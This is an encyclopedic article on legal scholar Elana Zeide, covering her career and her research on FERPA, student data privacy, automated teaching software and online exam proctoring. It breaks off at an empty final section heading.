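# Elana Zeide: legal scholar of education technology and AI

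## Legal training, practice and academic posts

Elana Zeide is an American legal scholar who studies privacy, education technology and artificial intelligence. She is an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska College of Law, where she has taught since 2020. She writes mostly about what happens when schools, colleges and employers use software to collect information about people and then rely on it to teach, grade, admit or hire them. She began with student records and the main US federal law on them, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). She then moved to online courses and automated teaching, and later to the tools that screen applicants for jobs and college places.

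Much of this work returns to the "permanent record", the feared lasting file of a student's conduct and performance that limits later opportunities. Zeide thinks digital learning brings such a file closer to reality, because a teaching platform can store the wrong answers and hesitations that a classroom teacher would soon forget. She mostly asks legal questions about who holds the information, who uses it to make decisions, and what a student can do about a bad decision.

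### Journalism, law school and practice

Zeide earned a bachelor's degree in American Studies from Yale in 1996. Before becoming a lawyer, she worked as a journalist and pop culture columnist in London and New York, according to Nebraska Law's faculty profile, *Elana Zeide*, which also lists the years of her degrees. She received a Master of Fine Arts from Columbia University's School of the Arts in 2003, then two law degrees from New York University (NYU), a JD in 2005 and a postgraduate LLM in 2012. At NYU, she was a Notes Editor of the law review.

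The first legal job listed on her Nebraska Law profile is litigation associate, a junior lawyer who handles court disputes, at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. She then worked as a legal analyst at Bloomberg Media before opening her own practice in privacy, media and platform law. The profile gives no dates for these jobs, but based on the date of her JD, she worked at Cravath in 2005 or later. She seems to have combined practice and research for a while. Data & Society's biography *Elana Zeide*, from about 2016, still described her as "an attorney, consultant, and scholar".

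### New York University

Zeide's first academic post was at NYU's Information Law Institute, a research center in the law school, where she was a Microsoft Research Fellow. The official biographies give no dates for her fellowships, but her publications suggest roughly when she held them. She was writing about student data by October 2014, and the Data & Society biography places her at NYU when her long article on FERPA, published in the *Drexel Law Review* in 2016, was still forthcoming.

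In this period she worked on privacy in early massive open online courses (MOOCs), which at first offered teaching from elite universities free to anyone with an internet connection. In May 2015 she published "Algorithms Can Be Lousy Fortunetellers" in *Slate*, about an app named Crystal whose description of her personality changed from one week to the next. She also gave a talk to librarians about student data, where *American Libraries* quoted her as saying that "intellectual privacy is at the core" of public concern. The term comes from the law professor Neil Richards and means freedom to explore ideas with nobody watching or judging.

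She wrote about the benefits of school data as well as its problems. In March 2016 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data policy, published a paper in which Zeide identified 19 studies where data had helped people evaluate a program, form a new strategy or examine problems of equity and bias. Two months later she wrote in the journal of the National Association of State Boards of Education about how states should handle student data. Much of this early work assumed that school data was useful and asked how to govern it, which may not be apparent from her later articles.

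### Princeton, Yale, Seton Hall and UCLA

By March 2017 Zeide had moved to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which describes itself as an interdisciplinary research center where engineering meets the social sciences (Princeton CITP, 2016). In May 2017 she led a session there on education technology and privacy. The session was part of *Law & Technology*, a workshop series on how technological change may unsettle the foundations of American democracy (Princeton CITP, 2017).

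Sources differ on Zeide's title at Princeton. Nebraska Law calls her an "Associate Research fellow", and so does *Elana Zeide*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado Boulder with which she is affiliated. The author's note to her 2017 *University of Miami Law Review* article, *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations*, gives "Associate Research Scholar". "Scholar" is more likely, because the note dates from her time in the post, while the later biographies are almost identical and probably derive from a single text.

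Two of Zeide's best-known articles date from the Princeton period. The Miami article examines laws that let companies use student data so long as the use serves an educational purpose. *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* (2017), published in the journal *Big Data*, examines how software that teaches, assesses and awards credentials without human intervention changes who makes decisions in a school. Sparks (2017) summarized the second article that June in *Education Week*, a trade newspaper read by teachers and administrators.

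Both articles also list a Yale affiliation. Zeide was then a visiting fellow at the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School center for the study of law and new information technology. In 2025 she was still connected to the project as an affiliated fellow.

She next held two temporary posts, at Seton Hall and UCLA, whose exact dates are harder to determine. Her biographies seem to list her fellowships from latest to earliest, which would put Seton Hall before UCLA and both between Princeton and Nebraska. She was a visiting assistant professor at Seton Hall University's law school in New Jersey. Seton Hall Law's *Full-Time Faculty* lists privacy law and cyber security among the school's specialties, and the school has an Institute for Privacy Protection.

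Zeide was a PULSE Fellow in Artificial Intelligence, Law and Policy at UCLA. PULSE, the Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence, dates from 2009 and examines how scientific findings influence law and policy. The fellowships were full-time research posts on the social, economic and legal implications of AI (UCLA Law, *The Science of Solid Policy*). They were funded by a $1.5 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker whose main funders were Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. UCLA law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re led the project, which covered much more than education. Its publishing platform launched in March 2019 with eight pieces on subjects that included national security, economic equality and intellectual property (UCLA Law, 2019).

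Zeide's writing was also moving toward AI. In 2019 she published *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* in EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine on college technology. The article discusses the use of AI to improve student retention, streamline enrollment and manage resources.

### Nebraska

Nebraska Law appointed Zeide an assistant professor, normally the first rank for American professors, in 2020. She joined as part of the new Nebraska Governance and Technology Center, which brings together faculty, students and researchers from several disciplines to work on digital technology. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln still called her an assistant professor in *Zeide's research highlights need for digital privacy laws* (September 24, 2025).

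Her courses are broader than her research. She has taught the law school's privacy course, its required course in professional responsibility, and a short introduction to technology regulation that starts with how computers and the internet work. She has also taught law to engineering managers. This may explain why the research archive SSRN lists her under Nebraska's "Schools of Law and Engineering" on its page for *The Silicon Ceiling* (2023).

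In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Zeide turned from schools to the labor market. The title is her name for an unseen, system-wide barrier to opportunity that arises when many gatekeepers rely on similar algorithms. Her other Nebraska work covers online proctoring software, which watches students during remote exams and flags suspected cheating, and wider surveillance in schools. She returned to FERPA at length in *Student Privacy's Student Neglect*, which the *George Washington Law Review* published in June 2025. She had first announced that article as "Student Privacy at 50: A Half-Century of Neglect".

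According to Nebraska Law, Zeide often presents papers and comments on other people's at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. She has also served on the executive committee of the Association of American Law Schools' defamation and privacy section. When the university interviewed her in 2025 about privacy policies, she said that "everyone, including me, just clicks 'I agree'", and that such agreement is not enough to ensure the data is used responsibly.

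### Collaborators, advisory roles and funding

Zeide writes mostly alone. Her main co-author is Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who wrote *Privacy in Context* (2010). According to NYU School of Law, Nissenbaum once directed the Information Law Institute and founded its Privacy Research Group. She and Zeide wrote *Learner Privacy in MOOCs and Virtual Education*, about online platforms that sell courses and credentials directly to learners.

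Zeide co-wrote a short education primer that Data & Society, a New York research institute on the social effects of data and automation, prepared for a 2014 workshop on civil rights. Alarcon, Zeide and colleagues (2014) observed in *Data & Civil Rights* that reformers expected a great deal from student data, but that so few people had assessed the programs that it was hard to tell who benefited. The other authors were Alex Rosenblat, Kate Wikelius, danah boyd, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Corrine Yu.

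Many more people have commented on Zeide's drafts or spoken alongside her than have written with her. She thanked several dozen colleagues in the Miami article and about twenty in the 2025 one. The law and technology scholars Jack Balkin, Woodrow Hartzog, Meg Leta Jones, Margot Kaminski and Neil Richards appear in both lists. Richards's influence is the easiest to see, since Zeide uses his idea of intellectual privacy throughout her work on classrooms. In March 2016 she took part in an NYU panel on data-driven education with Nissenbaum, the journalists Natasha Singer and Anya Kamenetz, and others. She has also co-hosted the podcast Tech Refactored.

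Zeide has advised education companies and nonprofits. Nebraska Law lists her on the advisory board of the Future of Privacy Forum, the Impact Research Advisory Council of Macmillan Learning, an educational publisher, and a task force at Blackboard, which sells course-management software to colleges. The task force worked on standards for the ethical and legal use of AI in higher education. A more recent Silicon Flatirons biography includes the first two roles but not the Blackboard one, so the task force may have finished its work. Earlier, she advised iKeepSafe, a nonprofit focused on children's online safety. Data & Society still lists her as an affiliate and says she consults on children's and students' privacy.

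Microsoft is the only corporate funder Zeide has disclosed in print. At the end of *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education*, she states that the company supported her research on privacy in early MOOCs while she was at NYU. These ties are relevant because companies that sell software to schools are among her main subjects. They are weak evidence that she goes easy on the industry, though, because in the same article she objected that schools were handing important educational decisions to private companies without public scrutiny.

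### The law she writes about

FERPA applies to schools and districts that receive federal money, and the government can withhold that money from a school with a policy or practice of violating the law. As Zeide explains in her Miami article, parents may inspect their child's education records and challenge anything inaccurate in them. A school also needs a parent's consent before it discloses information that could identify the child. These rights pass to the student when the student turns 18 or enters higher education. By July 2016 the consent rule had eighteen exceptions, for purposes such as emergencies, court proceedings and transfers to another school. The school official exception matters most from day to day. It lets schools share student data with staff and vendors doing the school's work. A company that runs a district's email or cafeteria accounts can qualify. The school determines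 who has a "legitimate educational interest" in the data, and it must keep "direct control" over the information, which it can do through a contract. It does not have to log each disclosure. The vendor generally may not pass the data on unless the school directs it to. Once a year the school must tell families whom it treats as a school official and what it regards as a legitimate interest, but it has wide freedom in defining both terms. In Zeide's view, schools therefore decide where student data goes far more than parents do.

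## Student privacy and whose interests the law protects

### The permanent record

Zeide's work on student privacy starts from a fear among some parents that she considered partly mistaken. They believed that state longitudinal data systems, the databases in which American states link information about the same students over many years, had become a single dossier on each child, open to colleges, employers and companies. Zeide called this a myth in the abstract of *The Proverbial "Permanent Record"*, a paper she published in October 2014 (abstract reposted by the privacy news site pogowasright.org, 2014). She wrote that agencies removed identifying details, kept data systems apart, and released identifiable records only to authorized recipients for specific purposes.

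She still took the fear seriously, and argued that much of it has little to do with permanence. Parents also worry about how sensitive the information is, how many people can see it, and whether someone will use a fact from the classroom to make an unrelated decision. Her recommendations were modest. Agencies should list the data they hold and be more open about what they do with it, and both agencies and private companies should be accountable for the data.

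People who favored the use of school data welcomed the reassuring part of this argument. The Data Quality Campaign's *Student Data Collection Fact and Fiction* (2016), a policy brief from a group that promotes education data, presented her paper and noted that federal law bars the Education Department from building a database of identifiable students. Spaces4Learning's *New Report on Student "Permanent Records" Separates Perception from Reality* (2014), a trade-press report on the campaign's advice, said that employers and the media cannot legally access an individual student's record. That is overstated, because a school may give anyone what it classes as "directory information", such as a student's name, address, photograph and awards, unless a parent has opted out in advance.

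Later evidence supports her main factual claim. *Shine a Light* (2026), a working paper that calls for more open education data, argues that outside researchers still have unreliable access to the state systems and must build relationships with officials to get it. It seems unlikely that employers can freely search databases that researchers struggle to access.

In a 2015 interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, *Is student privacy erased as classrooms turn digital?*, Zeide also distinguished student privacy from disputes over testing and curriculum. Many parents used "student privacy" to include their objections to standardized tests and to the Common Core, a set of shared standards for English and math that most states had adopted. Zeide thought how to test children was a question of education policy, while what a school may do with the results was a question of information policy.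 The second question would remain without the tests, because schools and online tutors would still hold sensitive records.

They also discussed the publisher Pearson, which had monitored students' public Twitter accounts for leaked questions from a Common Core test. Parents in New Jersey were furious. Zeide said the monitoring was legal, Pearson's contracts might require it, and it was hard to identify any harm to a student. She thought parents were upset because they had not expected a company to read their children's posts systematically.

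Polonetsky and Tene (2015), in *Who is Reading Whom Now*, also tried to separate privacy from the arguments over the Common Core and the role of business in schools. They concluded that "modest reforms" could resolve the more traditional privacy problems, such as how long to keep data and who may see it, though Zeide came to expect less from such reforms.

Zeide told Selinger that schools could not defer to all of parents' privacy preferences because the whole education system also has interests at stake. She also called "student privacy" a misnomer because the same records reflect on teachers and administrators, who have a stake in them. Both remarks seem at odds with her later work. By 2025 she again thought the name was wrong, but because the adults' interests had crowded out the students'.

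### From controlling access to limiting purposes

Zeide next examined FERPA itself. State legislators proposed more than 180 laws on student information in 2015, and *Student Privacy Principles for the Age of Big Data* (2016) opens with the widespread agreement that the statute was inadequate for new technology. Zeide added that schools, which make most of the decisions about student data, do so with little openness or accountability.

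In *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations* (2017), Zeide explained why FERPA's design had once made sense. A paper file had few uses: a school could evaluate a student with it, prove that the student had earned a credential, or give it to someone else. Controlling who saw the file therefore came close to controlling what anyone did with it.

That stopped being true once companies ran the software. A company that hosts a school's data is allowed to hold it, but can also analyze it for its own benefit. Teachers sign up for free apps without asking their district, and schools keep large amounts of information that no one has ever looked at. In a talk to librarians reported by American Libraries, Zeide warned that login times, device locations and other metadata reveal a great deal and that FERPA does not cover them. She was more careful in her 2017 article, writing that the statute does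 not mention metadata. A footnote there suggests that the gap concerns metadata without identifying details.

By Zeide's count, legislators had introduced 527 student privacy bills in 49 states since 2013, and 38 states had passed 91 of them. Most of these restated or strengthened FERPA's controls on access. Many also included an education purpose limitation, which lets companies use student data only for purposes a school performs or authorizes. California's version, which fifteen states had passed in some form, prohibits companies from profiling students except for "K–12 purposes". The law defines these as purposes that "customarily take place at the direction of" a school, teacher or district. Colorado instead tied permitted uses to the contract between the school and the company.

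Zeide objects that these definitions are nearly circular, because a use is educational if a school asks for it. The company must follow a procedure to get approval from the right person, but very little limits what that person can approve. California does prohibit companies from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising, and Zeide accepts that the reforms help with commercial use. In 2015 she had praised new state rules for regulating online companies directly. She now argued that they fail to control how schools, or companies acting on their behalf, use the data.

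She identified five limits of this approach. One is that educational and non-educational purposes are not mutually exclusive, so a rule that sorts every use into one or the other handles some cases poorly. A company may use a student's answers to choose the next exercise, which is educational, and at the same time to gauge demand for a future product, which is commercial. Knowing who uses the data doesn't resolve this, because schools can profit from student data and companies often have good business reasons to improve learning.

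Another limit is that a school's purpose may not serve its students. When records were kept on paper, the interests of schools and students usually coincided. When a college shared records with an accreditor, for example, its students benefited from attending an accredited college. Predictive software makes conflicts more likely. A college that can identify struggling students early can help them, or it can move its resources to students who are more likely to stay.

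Zeide gives the example of a university president who wanted to pressure the freshmen most at risk of dropping out to leave within their first month, so that the university would report better retention for the rankings. Suppose 400 freshmen arrive and 80 of them will drop out before their second year. The retention rate is 320 out of 400, or 80 percent. If the university gets 25 of those 80 to leave before it officially counts the class, the rate rises to 320 out of 375, or about 85 percent, even though the same number of students stay.

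The usual privacy rules would not stop the president's plan. Nobody outside the university needs to see the data, so limits on disclosure have no effect. A company that calculates the risk scores does so at the university's direction and can qualify under the school official exception. California's law covers only K–12 schools, but a similar law for universities would probably allow the plan too, because universities customarily try to improve retention. Zeide does not explain how the president meant to identify the students, so the case is better evidence of a motive than of what any particular software did.

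It also raises a difficulty for her position, because even if the law required schools to use data in students' interests, somebody would have to decide what those interests were. A defender of the plan could say that a student who is going to fail is better off leaving in September than after paying a year's tuition.

The other three limits are that schools try out unproven tools on students who cannot realistically refuse, that constant recording may discourage learning, and that software increasingly determines what schools teach and measure. In discussing the second, Zeide returned to the permanent record, which she now thought schools could literally create by keeping detailed data indefinitely. In 2014 she had written about state databases, but here she meant the software that students use every day.

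Zeide looked for solutions in codes of ethics that universities and researchers had written for themselves. Under one code, from a 2014 convention at Asilomar, researchers should use learning data to reduce inequality. The Open University in Britain tells its staff not to define students solely by visible data. Zeide liked that these codes set out what data should be used for. But she doubted that one standard could suit all American schools, and she did not propose a rule of her own.

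### Parents, schools and the missing student

In *Student Privacy's Student Neglect* (2025), Zeide asks whom the law is meant to serve. She starts from the premise that most "student privacy" laws give schoolchildren few rights and no privacy from parents or teachers. She illustrates this with several students, including Priya, whose school laptop records her searches after hours and whose school passes the resulting warnings to her parents. Another student, Jordan, is nonbinary and has not told their family, but a proposed state law would require teachers to tell the family. Requiring parental consent helps neither student, because their parents are among the people they need privacy from.

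Her second premise is that much of the law is "parent-centric", meaning it treats privacy as something parents control. FERPA followed press reports about secret school files. In one account, a father could discover that a teacher had called his son "strangely introspective" in third grade, but he had no way to challenge it. Senator James Buckley, who introduced the law, also wanted to stop schools from trying to change children's values. A companion statute, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, began in 1974 as a right to inspect experimental teaching materials. Congress later required parental consent for certain surveys on subjects such as politics, mental health and sex, and then let parents opt their children out of others. In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a Parents Bill of Rights Act, which did not become law. Zeide reads the bill as effectively abolishing the school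 official exception.

Zeide makes three criticisms of this approach: parents cannot keep track of the technology, since the average district uses 2,600 products; the law treats six-year-olds much like seventeen-year-olds; and it assumes that parents and children want the same thing. The third criticism is the strongest, because better notices and simpler forms would not fix the problem. The first has weaker support than Zeide suggests. She says that the volume of technology overwhelms even the most dedicated parents, but the survey she cites found only that 37 percent of American adults felt overwhelmed by managing their privacy online.

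Her third premise is that the rest of the law is "school-centric" and trusts schools to decide. Schools and colleges complained that FERPA was unworkable, and in December 1974, a month after it took effect, Congress loosened it. New regulations made it easier to share data with technology companies in 2008, and with auditors and the state databases in 2011. Zeide accepts that schools had practical reasons for wanting these changes. A teacher who needed every parent's consent for every use of data could hardly teach a class as a group.

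Schools can misuse data too. In Pasco County, Florida, the school district shared grades and disciplinary records with local law enforcement, which used them to label children as potential criminals and then visited the children at home. A family that disputes a record can ask for a hearing, but the official who wrote the record, or a colleague, may decide the outcome.

Zeide takes the point about hearings from the law professor Fanna Gamal. Gamal had already argued in *The Private Life of Education* (2023) that the law concentrates on disclosure outside schools and neglects privacy violations inside them. Much of Zeide's case against schools was therefore familiar, though she describes her article as the first conceptual analysis of student privacy law. Her claim that parents' rights and schools' discretion fail students in similar ways is more original.

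The two approaches clashed in the dispute over inBloom, a nonprofit funded by the Gates Foundation. In 2013 it offered a shared database with better security than many schools had. Administrators liked it, but parents objected to the lack of consent and to the involvement of companies, and inBloom announced its closure within about a year. States then passed a wave of privacy laws, some of which hurt students. Where schools needed parental consent to share information, they could not nominate some students for scholarships. Consent rules for video recording made it harder to accommodate students with disabilities.

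Zeide uses this history to identify three faults in both approaches. Neither treats students as the people with the most at stake. Both treat students as children who need protection rather than as learners, and neither accounts for the role privacy plays in learning itself.

The third fault concerns intellectual privacy. Students have to try things and get them wrong, and they may stop doing so if a system records every attempt. Zeide described two such effects in 2017. People who know they are being watched say and do less (a chilling effect), and they move toward what they take to be the majority opinion, sometimes without noticing (a conforming effect). She therefore thinks privacy helps education work, in addition to keeping outsiders away from the data. This is plausible, but the evidence in the 2025 article is uneven. She says the researchers Alan Rubel and Kyle M.L. Jones "demonstrate"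 that school surveillance makes students less willing to seek help, yet one of the two works she cites is an article on information ethics. She also calls for more research on how students experience privacy.

### Six principles

Zeide calls her alternative the student-centric paradigm, under which the law would put students before parents and schools. The first of its six principles is that students should gain control over their information as they mature. The second protects intellectual privacy, for example by keeping search histories confidential and leaving libraries and art rooms free of monitoring. Under the third, schools should make sure that surveillance does not fall hardest on disadvantaged students, and should use data to find and correct inequalities.

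The fourth principle is technological due process, the ability to learn of, understand and contest a decision made by an automated system. The fifth, on democratic values, would give students a voice in the rules, perhaps through advisory boards. Under the sixth, responsible data stewardship, schools and companies would owe students duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, and would have to put students' interests ahead of their own. Zeide adapts this from the "information fiduciary", a business that takes on special duties because people trust it with their information.

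The first principle is the most concrete, because Zeide sketches age tiers for consent. Parents would decide for elementary school students, middle school students would have limited autonomy, and high school students would largely control their own information, with parental oversight only in "the most sensitive domains". She does not list these domains, and the exception could take away much of the control that the rule gives older students. Jordan's gender identity, for example, is among the most sensitive kinds of information, and Jordan wants to keep it from their parents. The tiers also still rely partly on consent, and if busy parents cannot assess 2,600 products, a fifteen-year-old is unlikely to do better. Zeide answers that schools should gradually teach students to manage their privacy, and that the duties in the sixth principle would protect them in the meantime.

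### Objections and enforcement

One objection is that children are too immature to make these decisions. Zeide replies that protection and independence are matters of degree, so the law can transfer control in stages. This is a good answer to anyone who would give children no say at all, but it does not settle when each stage should begin, and she offers no test of maturity beyond the three levels of school.

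Parents' rights are harder to deal with. Zeide accepts that American law treats parents' interest in raising their children as a fundamental right, which she traces to Supreme Court decisions of 1923 and 1925. She replies that children have their own interests, which sometimes conflict with their parents' wishes. But Congress cannot override a constitutional right by statute, and she does not explain how a law that kept a sixteen-year-old's records from their parents would survive a court challenge.

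Schools may also say that they need discretion to operate. Zeide thinks this objection assumes that either parents or institutions must be in control, and she adds that privacy can improve learning. Her reply is thin because it doesn't address who will test the software for bias and hear the appeals. She acknowledges elsewhere that many schools lack the money and trained staff. She also doesn't list student safety among the objections, although some monitoring software is meant to alert adults when a student may be in danger, and confidential search histories would make that harder.

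The largest gap is enforcement, though Zeide explains well why the current system fails. The Education Department has never withdrawn a school's funding under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue over violations, which left the department as the only enforcer. Its inspector general found in 2018 that some complaints had gone unresolved for years. That same year, the department warned schools about the College Board, which had surveyed students before its tests and sold the information to colleges. New York did not obtain a $750,000 settlement from the College Board until 2024.

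Zeide wants the law to regulate education companies directly, but she does not say who would enforce the new duties, what the penalties would be, or whether students could sue. She writes that the details of reform are "beyond the scope" of the article. This omission matters because the reforms rely so heavily on the sixth principle. The freshmen whom the university president wanted to push out already held their own rights under FERPA, so transferring rights from parents to students would not have helped them. A duty of loyalty might have protected them, but only if someone could enforce it.

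## Software that teaches, assesses and monitors students

### Courses without a school

FERPA applies to schools, so a student's rights depend partly on whether there is a school between the student and the software company. In *Learner Privacy in MOOCs and Virtual Education*, published in *Theory and Research in Education* in 2018, Zeide and Helen Nissenbaum examined what happens when there is no school in between.

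Zeide and Nissenbaum argue that MOOC providers fall outside student privacy law because they collect information directly from learners. The providers can share this information widely without the learners' consent, even for purposes unrelated to education. Zeide and Nissenbaum assess the practice using contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. Zeide and Nissenbaum think the platforms present themselves as educators while following the norms of a commercial marketplace. In their view, this undermines purposes of education such as democracy, equal opportunity and personal development, and platforms should do more than comply with data rules.

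The law was less settled when these platforms were new. EdSurge (2014) noted that edX and Coursera, two of the main providers, took opposing views on whether FERPA covered data about their students. The answer probably depends on whether a college is involved. A college that uses a platform's course in its own curriculum still has duties under FERPA, but a person who signs up alone has no school to hold responsible.

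By 2017 the largest platforms had also narrowed their focus to vocational and professional subjects and were charging for participation or certificates. Someone who pays for a job credential looks more like an ordinary customer, which makes commercial norms easier to defend, but the record matters more if an employer may see it. *On the Ethical Issues Posed by the Exploitation of Users' Data* describes a survey of learners across three MOOCs about uses of their data, including sending their performance records to recruiters. Younger people were less resistant to the use of their data. This complicates a theory that relies on shared norms, because the norms may be shifting. But people can tolerate a practice without approving of it, and they may not notice some of the effects that concern Zeide and Nissenbaum, such as a narrower range of opinions in class discussion.

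### Informing a teacher or replacing one

In *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* (2017), Zeide distinguishes two ways of using similar software in public schools. In data-informed teaching, the software analyzes students' work and a teacher decides what to do. The software might trace a poor chemistry grade to an algebra concept that the student missed a year earlier, or mark each student red, yellow or green according to how likely they are to pass. In data-driven teaching, the software makes the decision itself and delivers the next lesson.

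Zeide gives a simplified example of an automated tutor, in which a student needs three tries to solve a practice problem. The software adds this to the student's profile and can then either play a new video or send the student back to earlier lectures. Among past students whose profiles showed the same pattern, 70 percent of those who watched a new video answered the next set of questions correctly, compared with 55 percent of those who reviewed old material, so the software plays the video.

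If those percentages hold, giving the video to 100 such students would lead to about 70 successes, 15 more than the review would, which is a large gain for a small change in teaching. But the other 30 would still fail, and the percentages don't show whether none, some or all of them would have succeeded with the review. A teacher who knows the students may be able to tell, which is why Zeide worries that probabilities cannot account for a student's particular circumstances. The comparison could also be misleading if past students chose for themselves, since stronger students may have preferred the new videos.

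A data-informed system would show the same two percentages and leave the choice to the teacher. Zeide cites Ryan Baker, a researcher in learning analytics, who argued in 2016 for "stupid" tutoring systems that inform intelligent humans instead of replacing them. On this view, the software only has to detect something useful and report it to someone who can act on it, so it does not need a sophisticated model of teaching. Most school software worked roughly like this when Zeide was writing, and she acknowledged that smart tutors had not yet reached the mainstream. Her article was therefore largely a warning about where schools were heading. The distinction can also matter less in practice, because a teacher with 150 students may simply follow the red, yellow and green markers.

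Automated teaching software can let students move at their own pace, and it may diagnose a problem more precisely than a harried teacher can. Reformers hoped it would help most in crowded schools with little money. They also wanted schools to award credit for demonstrated skills instead of hours in class, which might help students from less prestigious institutions compete. Zeide accepts that teachers may be biased, and that a grade can depend on whether the teacher marked the work before or after lunch. But she argues that software can be consistent without being objective, since it can repeat the same bias every time.

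### Changes that remain when the software works

Most debate about these tools concerns whether they improve results, invade privacy or treat students unequally. Zeide sets those questions aside and argues that three structural changes occur "even in an impossibly perfect world" where the tools work as intended, companies use data only for school purposes, and the analysis has no hidden bias. Better engineering wouldn't address her argument, because it is about who makes the decisions in a school. But a school could accept that all three changes are real and still think that much better results were worth it, and Zeide does not try to weigh one against the other.

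One change is constant recording. In an ordinary classroom, a teacher corrects a mistake in practice, a later exam counts toward the grade, and the transcript shows only the grade. A platform can use the same answers to correct students, grade them and report on them. Supporters like this because continuous assessment could replace occasional high-stakes tests. Zeide thinks it raises the stakes of every mistake, and she compares how classroom mistakes are forgotten to how juvenile criminal records are expunged. Of the three changes, this one seems the easiest to limit. A school could require the company to delete practice answers at the end of each term, although students would still know the software was recording them until then.

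Decisions also move from teachers to vendors. A parent who disagrees with a teacher's decision can talk to the teacher, but when software has made the decision, the parent has to deal with a distant company and may not understand its explanation. Teachers lose some freedom too, to the extent that schools defer to the software. Zeide expects this to be worse in poor schools, which may rely almost entirely on automated decisions while richer schools pay teachers to review and override them. As part of the remedy, she wanted platforms to disclose information such as the research behind their benchmarks (Sparks, 2017, *Just Having Data Changes How Schools Make Decisions*).

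Private companies have long influenced teaching through textbooks and tests, but this software also chooses the next lesson for each child. Baker's approach would help because the teacher would keep the final decision. It would do little to limit data collection, since a dashboard needs much the same data as an automated tutor.

Finally, the software helps define what counts as learning. Zeide contrasts this with online shopping, where a website may influence which widget a customer buys but doesn't change the widget. In education, someone has to divide a subject into concepts, decide what competence means and choose how to measure it. The tutor in her example measures success by whether a student answers the next set of questions correctly, so a student who forgets everything a month later would still count as a success. Zeide fears that schools will neglect aims that are hard to measure,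 such as civic participation and intellectual fulfillment.

Conventional exams have this problem too, and Zeide accepts that ordinary grading involves interpretation. Part of her case is also dated. She wrote in 2017 that computer platforms could not capture "soft" skills such as teamwork. Language models can now respond to essays and open discussion, so software can assess a much wider range of work, but the question of who should choose the standard remains open.

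She has since applied the same reasoning to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Zeide (2025), in *Expanding the paradigm*, argues that using it for high-stakes decisions shifts discretion from experts in a field to people who are not accountable, and that these systems shape a field's goals through what they measure. Her examples are credit and criminal risk, so the article extends her argument beyond education but adds no new evidence about classrooms. Her chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law* (2025), which Bell (2025), in *Book Review*, cites on privacy, covers the limits of American privacy law in general and is not about education.

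### Online proctoring

Zeide's 2017 argument assumed that the software worked, but in her view online proctoring software did not. When schools moved to remote teaching during the pandemic, administrators feared widespread cheating on unsupervised exams, and many bought software to watch the students. Zeide (2022), in *Big Proctor*, calls the result an "epic fail".

Remote proctoring products use video, audio and facial recognition, partly to confirm who is taking the exam. BCcampus, a Canadian organization that supports colleges, criticizes them in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*. It describes some systems that lock students out because they fail to detect a face, and others that interrupt the exam when they mistake a reflection or a photograph for another person. Some systems also calculate a suspicion score, and some can end an exam with no live human oversight.

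Zeide reports that the software did not account for foreseeable differences among students. It misidentified people and raised false flags, which put test-takers from marginalized communities at a disadvantage. BCcampus notes that facial detection fails more often for students of color, and that flags for "abnormal" behavior rely on assumptions about how bodies normally move. Zeide also blames schools for introducing the software without enough training, openness or oversight. The software harmed students' academic work, reputations and mental health as well as their privacy.

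False flags would be a problem even with fairly accurate software, because most students don't cheat. In a hypothetical exam, 40 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software catches 30 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 960, or 48 students. More than 60 percent of the 78 flagged students would be innocent. A school should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look at the recording, not as proof of cheating.

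Zeide finds that biometric privacy, consumer protection and antidiscrimination laws give these students little recourse. FERPA also does little to control schools' use of technology, but she argues that its overlooked rights to review records, have them explained and contest them could provide some technological due process. A college student could ask to see the recording and the flags if they count as education records, which they probably do if the college or its vendor keeps them. The college must provide access within 45 days and respond to reasonable requests for an explanation. A student who challenges the record at a hearing and loses may add a statement to the record.

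The FERPA route would be most useful when the error is easy to show, such as when the "second person" in the room was a poster. It would help less when a professor has watched the recording and concluded that the student cheated, because courts and the Education Department have generally held that the right to amend records covers errors but not academic judgments. Explanations could also lack detail, since a college may not know how its vendor calculates a suspicion score. 45 days is a long time for a student who needs a grade to graduate. Zeide calls the FERPA route a stop-gap, which seems right, particularly as students cannot sue under the statute.

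She therefore also recommends a moratorium on online proctoring until companies show that their products are accurate and fair. She wants schools to reject software that relies on prolonged surveillance and "pseudoscientific" profiling as well. The two recommendations are not fully consistent, because a product shown to be accurate and fair would satisfy the first, but the second would still rule it out if it had to watch students for a whole exam. If schools followed both, the moratorium might never end for much of the industry. The second recommendation is closer to her 2017 position that some harms remain even when the technology works.

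The legal scholar Lindsey Barrett argues more directly, in *Rejecting Test Surveillance in Higher Education* (2022), that colleges should abandon remote proctoring software. She finds the evidence that it prevents cheating weak at best, and the harm to students clear, including severe anxiety and discriminatory flags. She does not think this is one of the many cases where colleges have to balance competing interests. Her proposal is easier to carry out than Zeide's because nobody has to decide how much accuracy is enough. It would also mean giving up a product that might improve, although Barrett would say that surveillance based on distrust is a poor way to teach in any case.

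Defenders of proctoring reply that exams need some policing. If cheating is easy, honest students lose out and their degrees may be worth less. Remote exams also help people who cannot get to a campus or test center. Wharton Magazine's *The Surveillance State of Education* makes this case and quotes Dylan Singh, an accounting student, who says proctoring gives students "the right to learn". It also acknowledges that the technology is not equipped for hands-on laboratory tests and that vendors have yet to meet the needs of some students and faculty.

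The defense is persuasive about supervision but weaker on automated flags. A college could hold important exams in person, pay people to supervise remote ones, or set open-book exams and projects that need less policing. Each option has drawbacks, and in-person exams would be hardest on the distant students whom defenders want to help. Chatbots have made unsupervised written work harder to trust, which strengthens the case for some supervision, but they haven't made suspicion scores more reliable.

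### Ad hoc adoption and the restrictions of 2026

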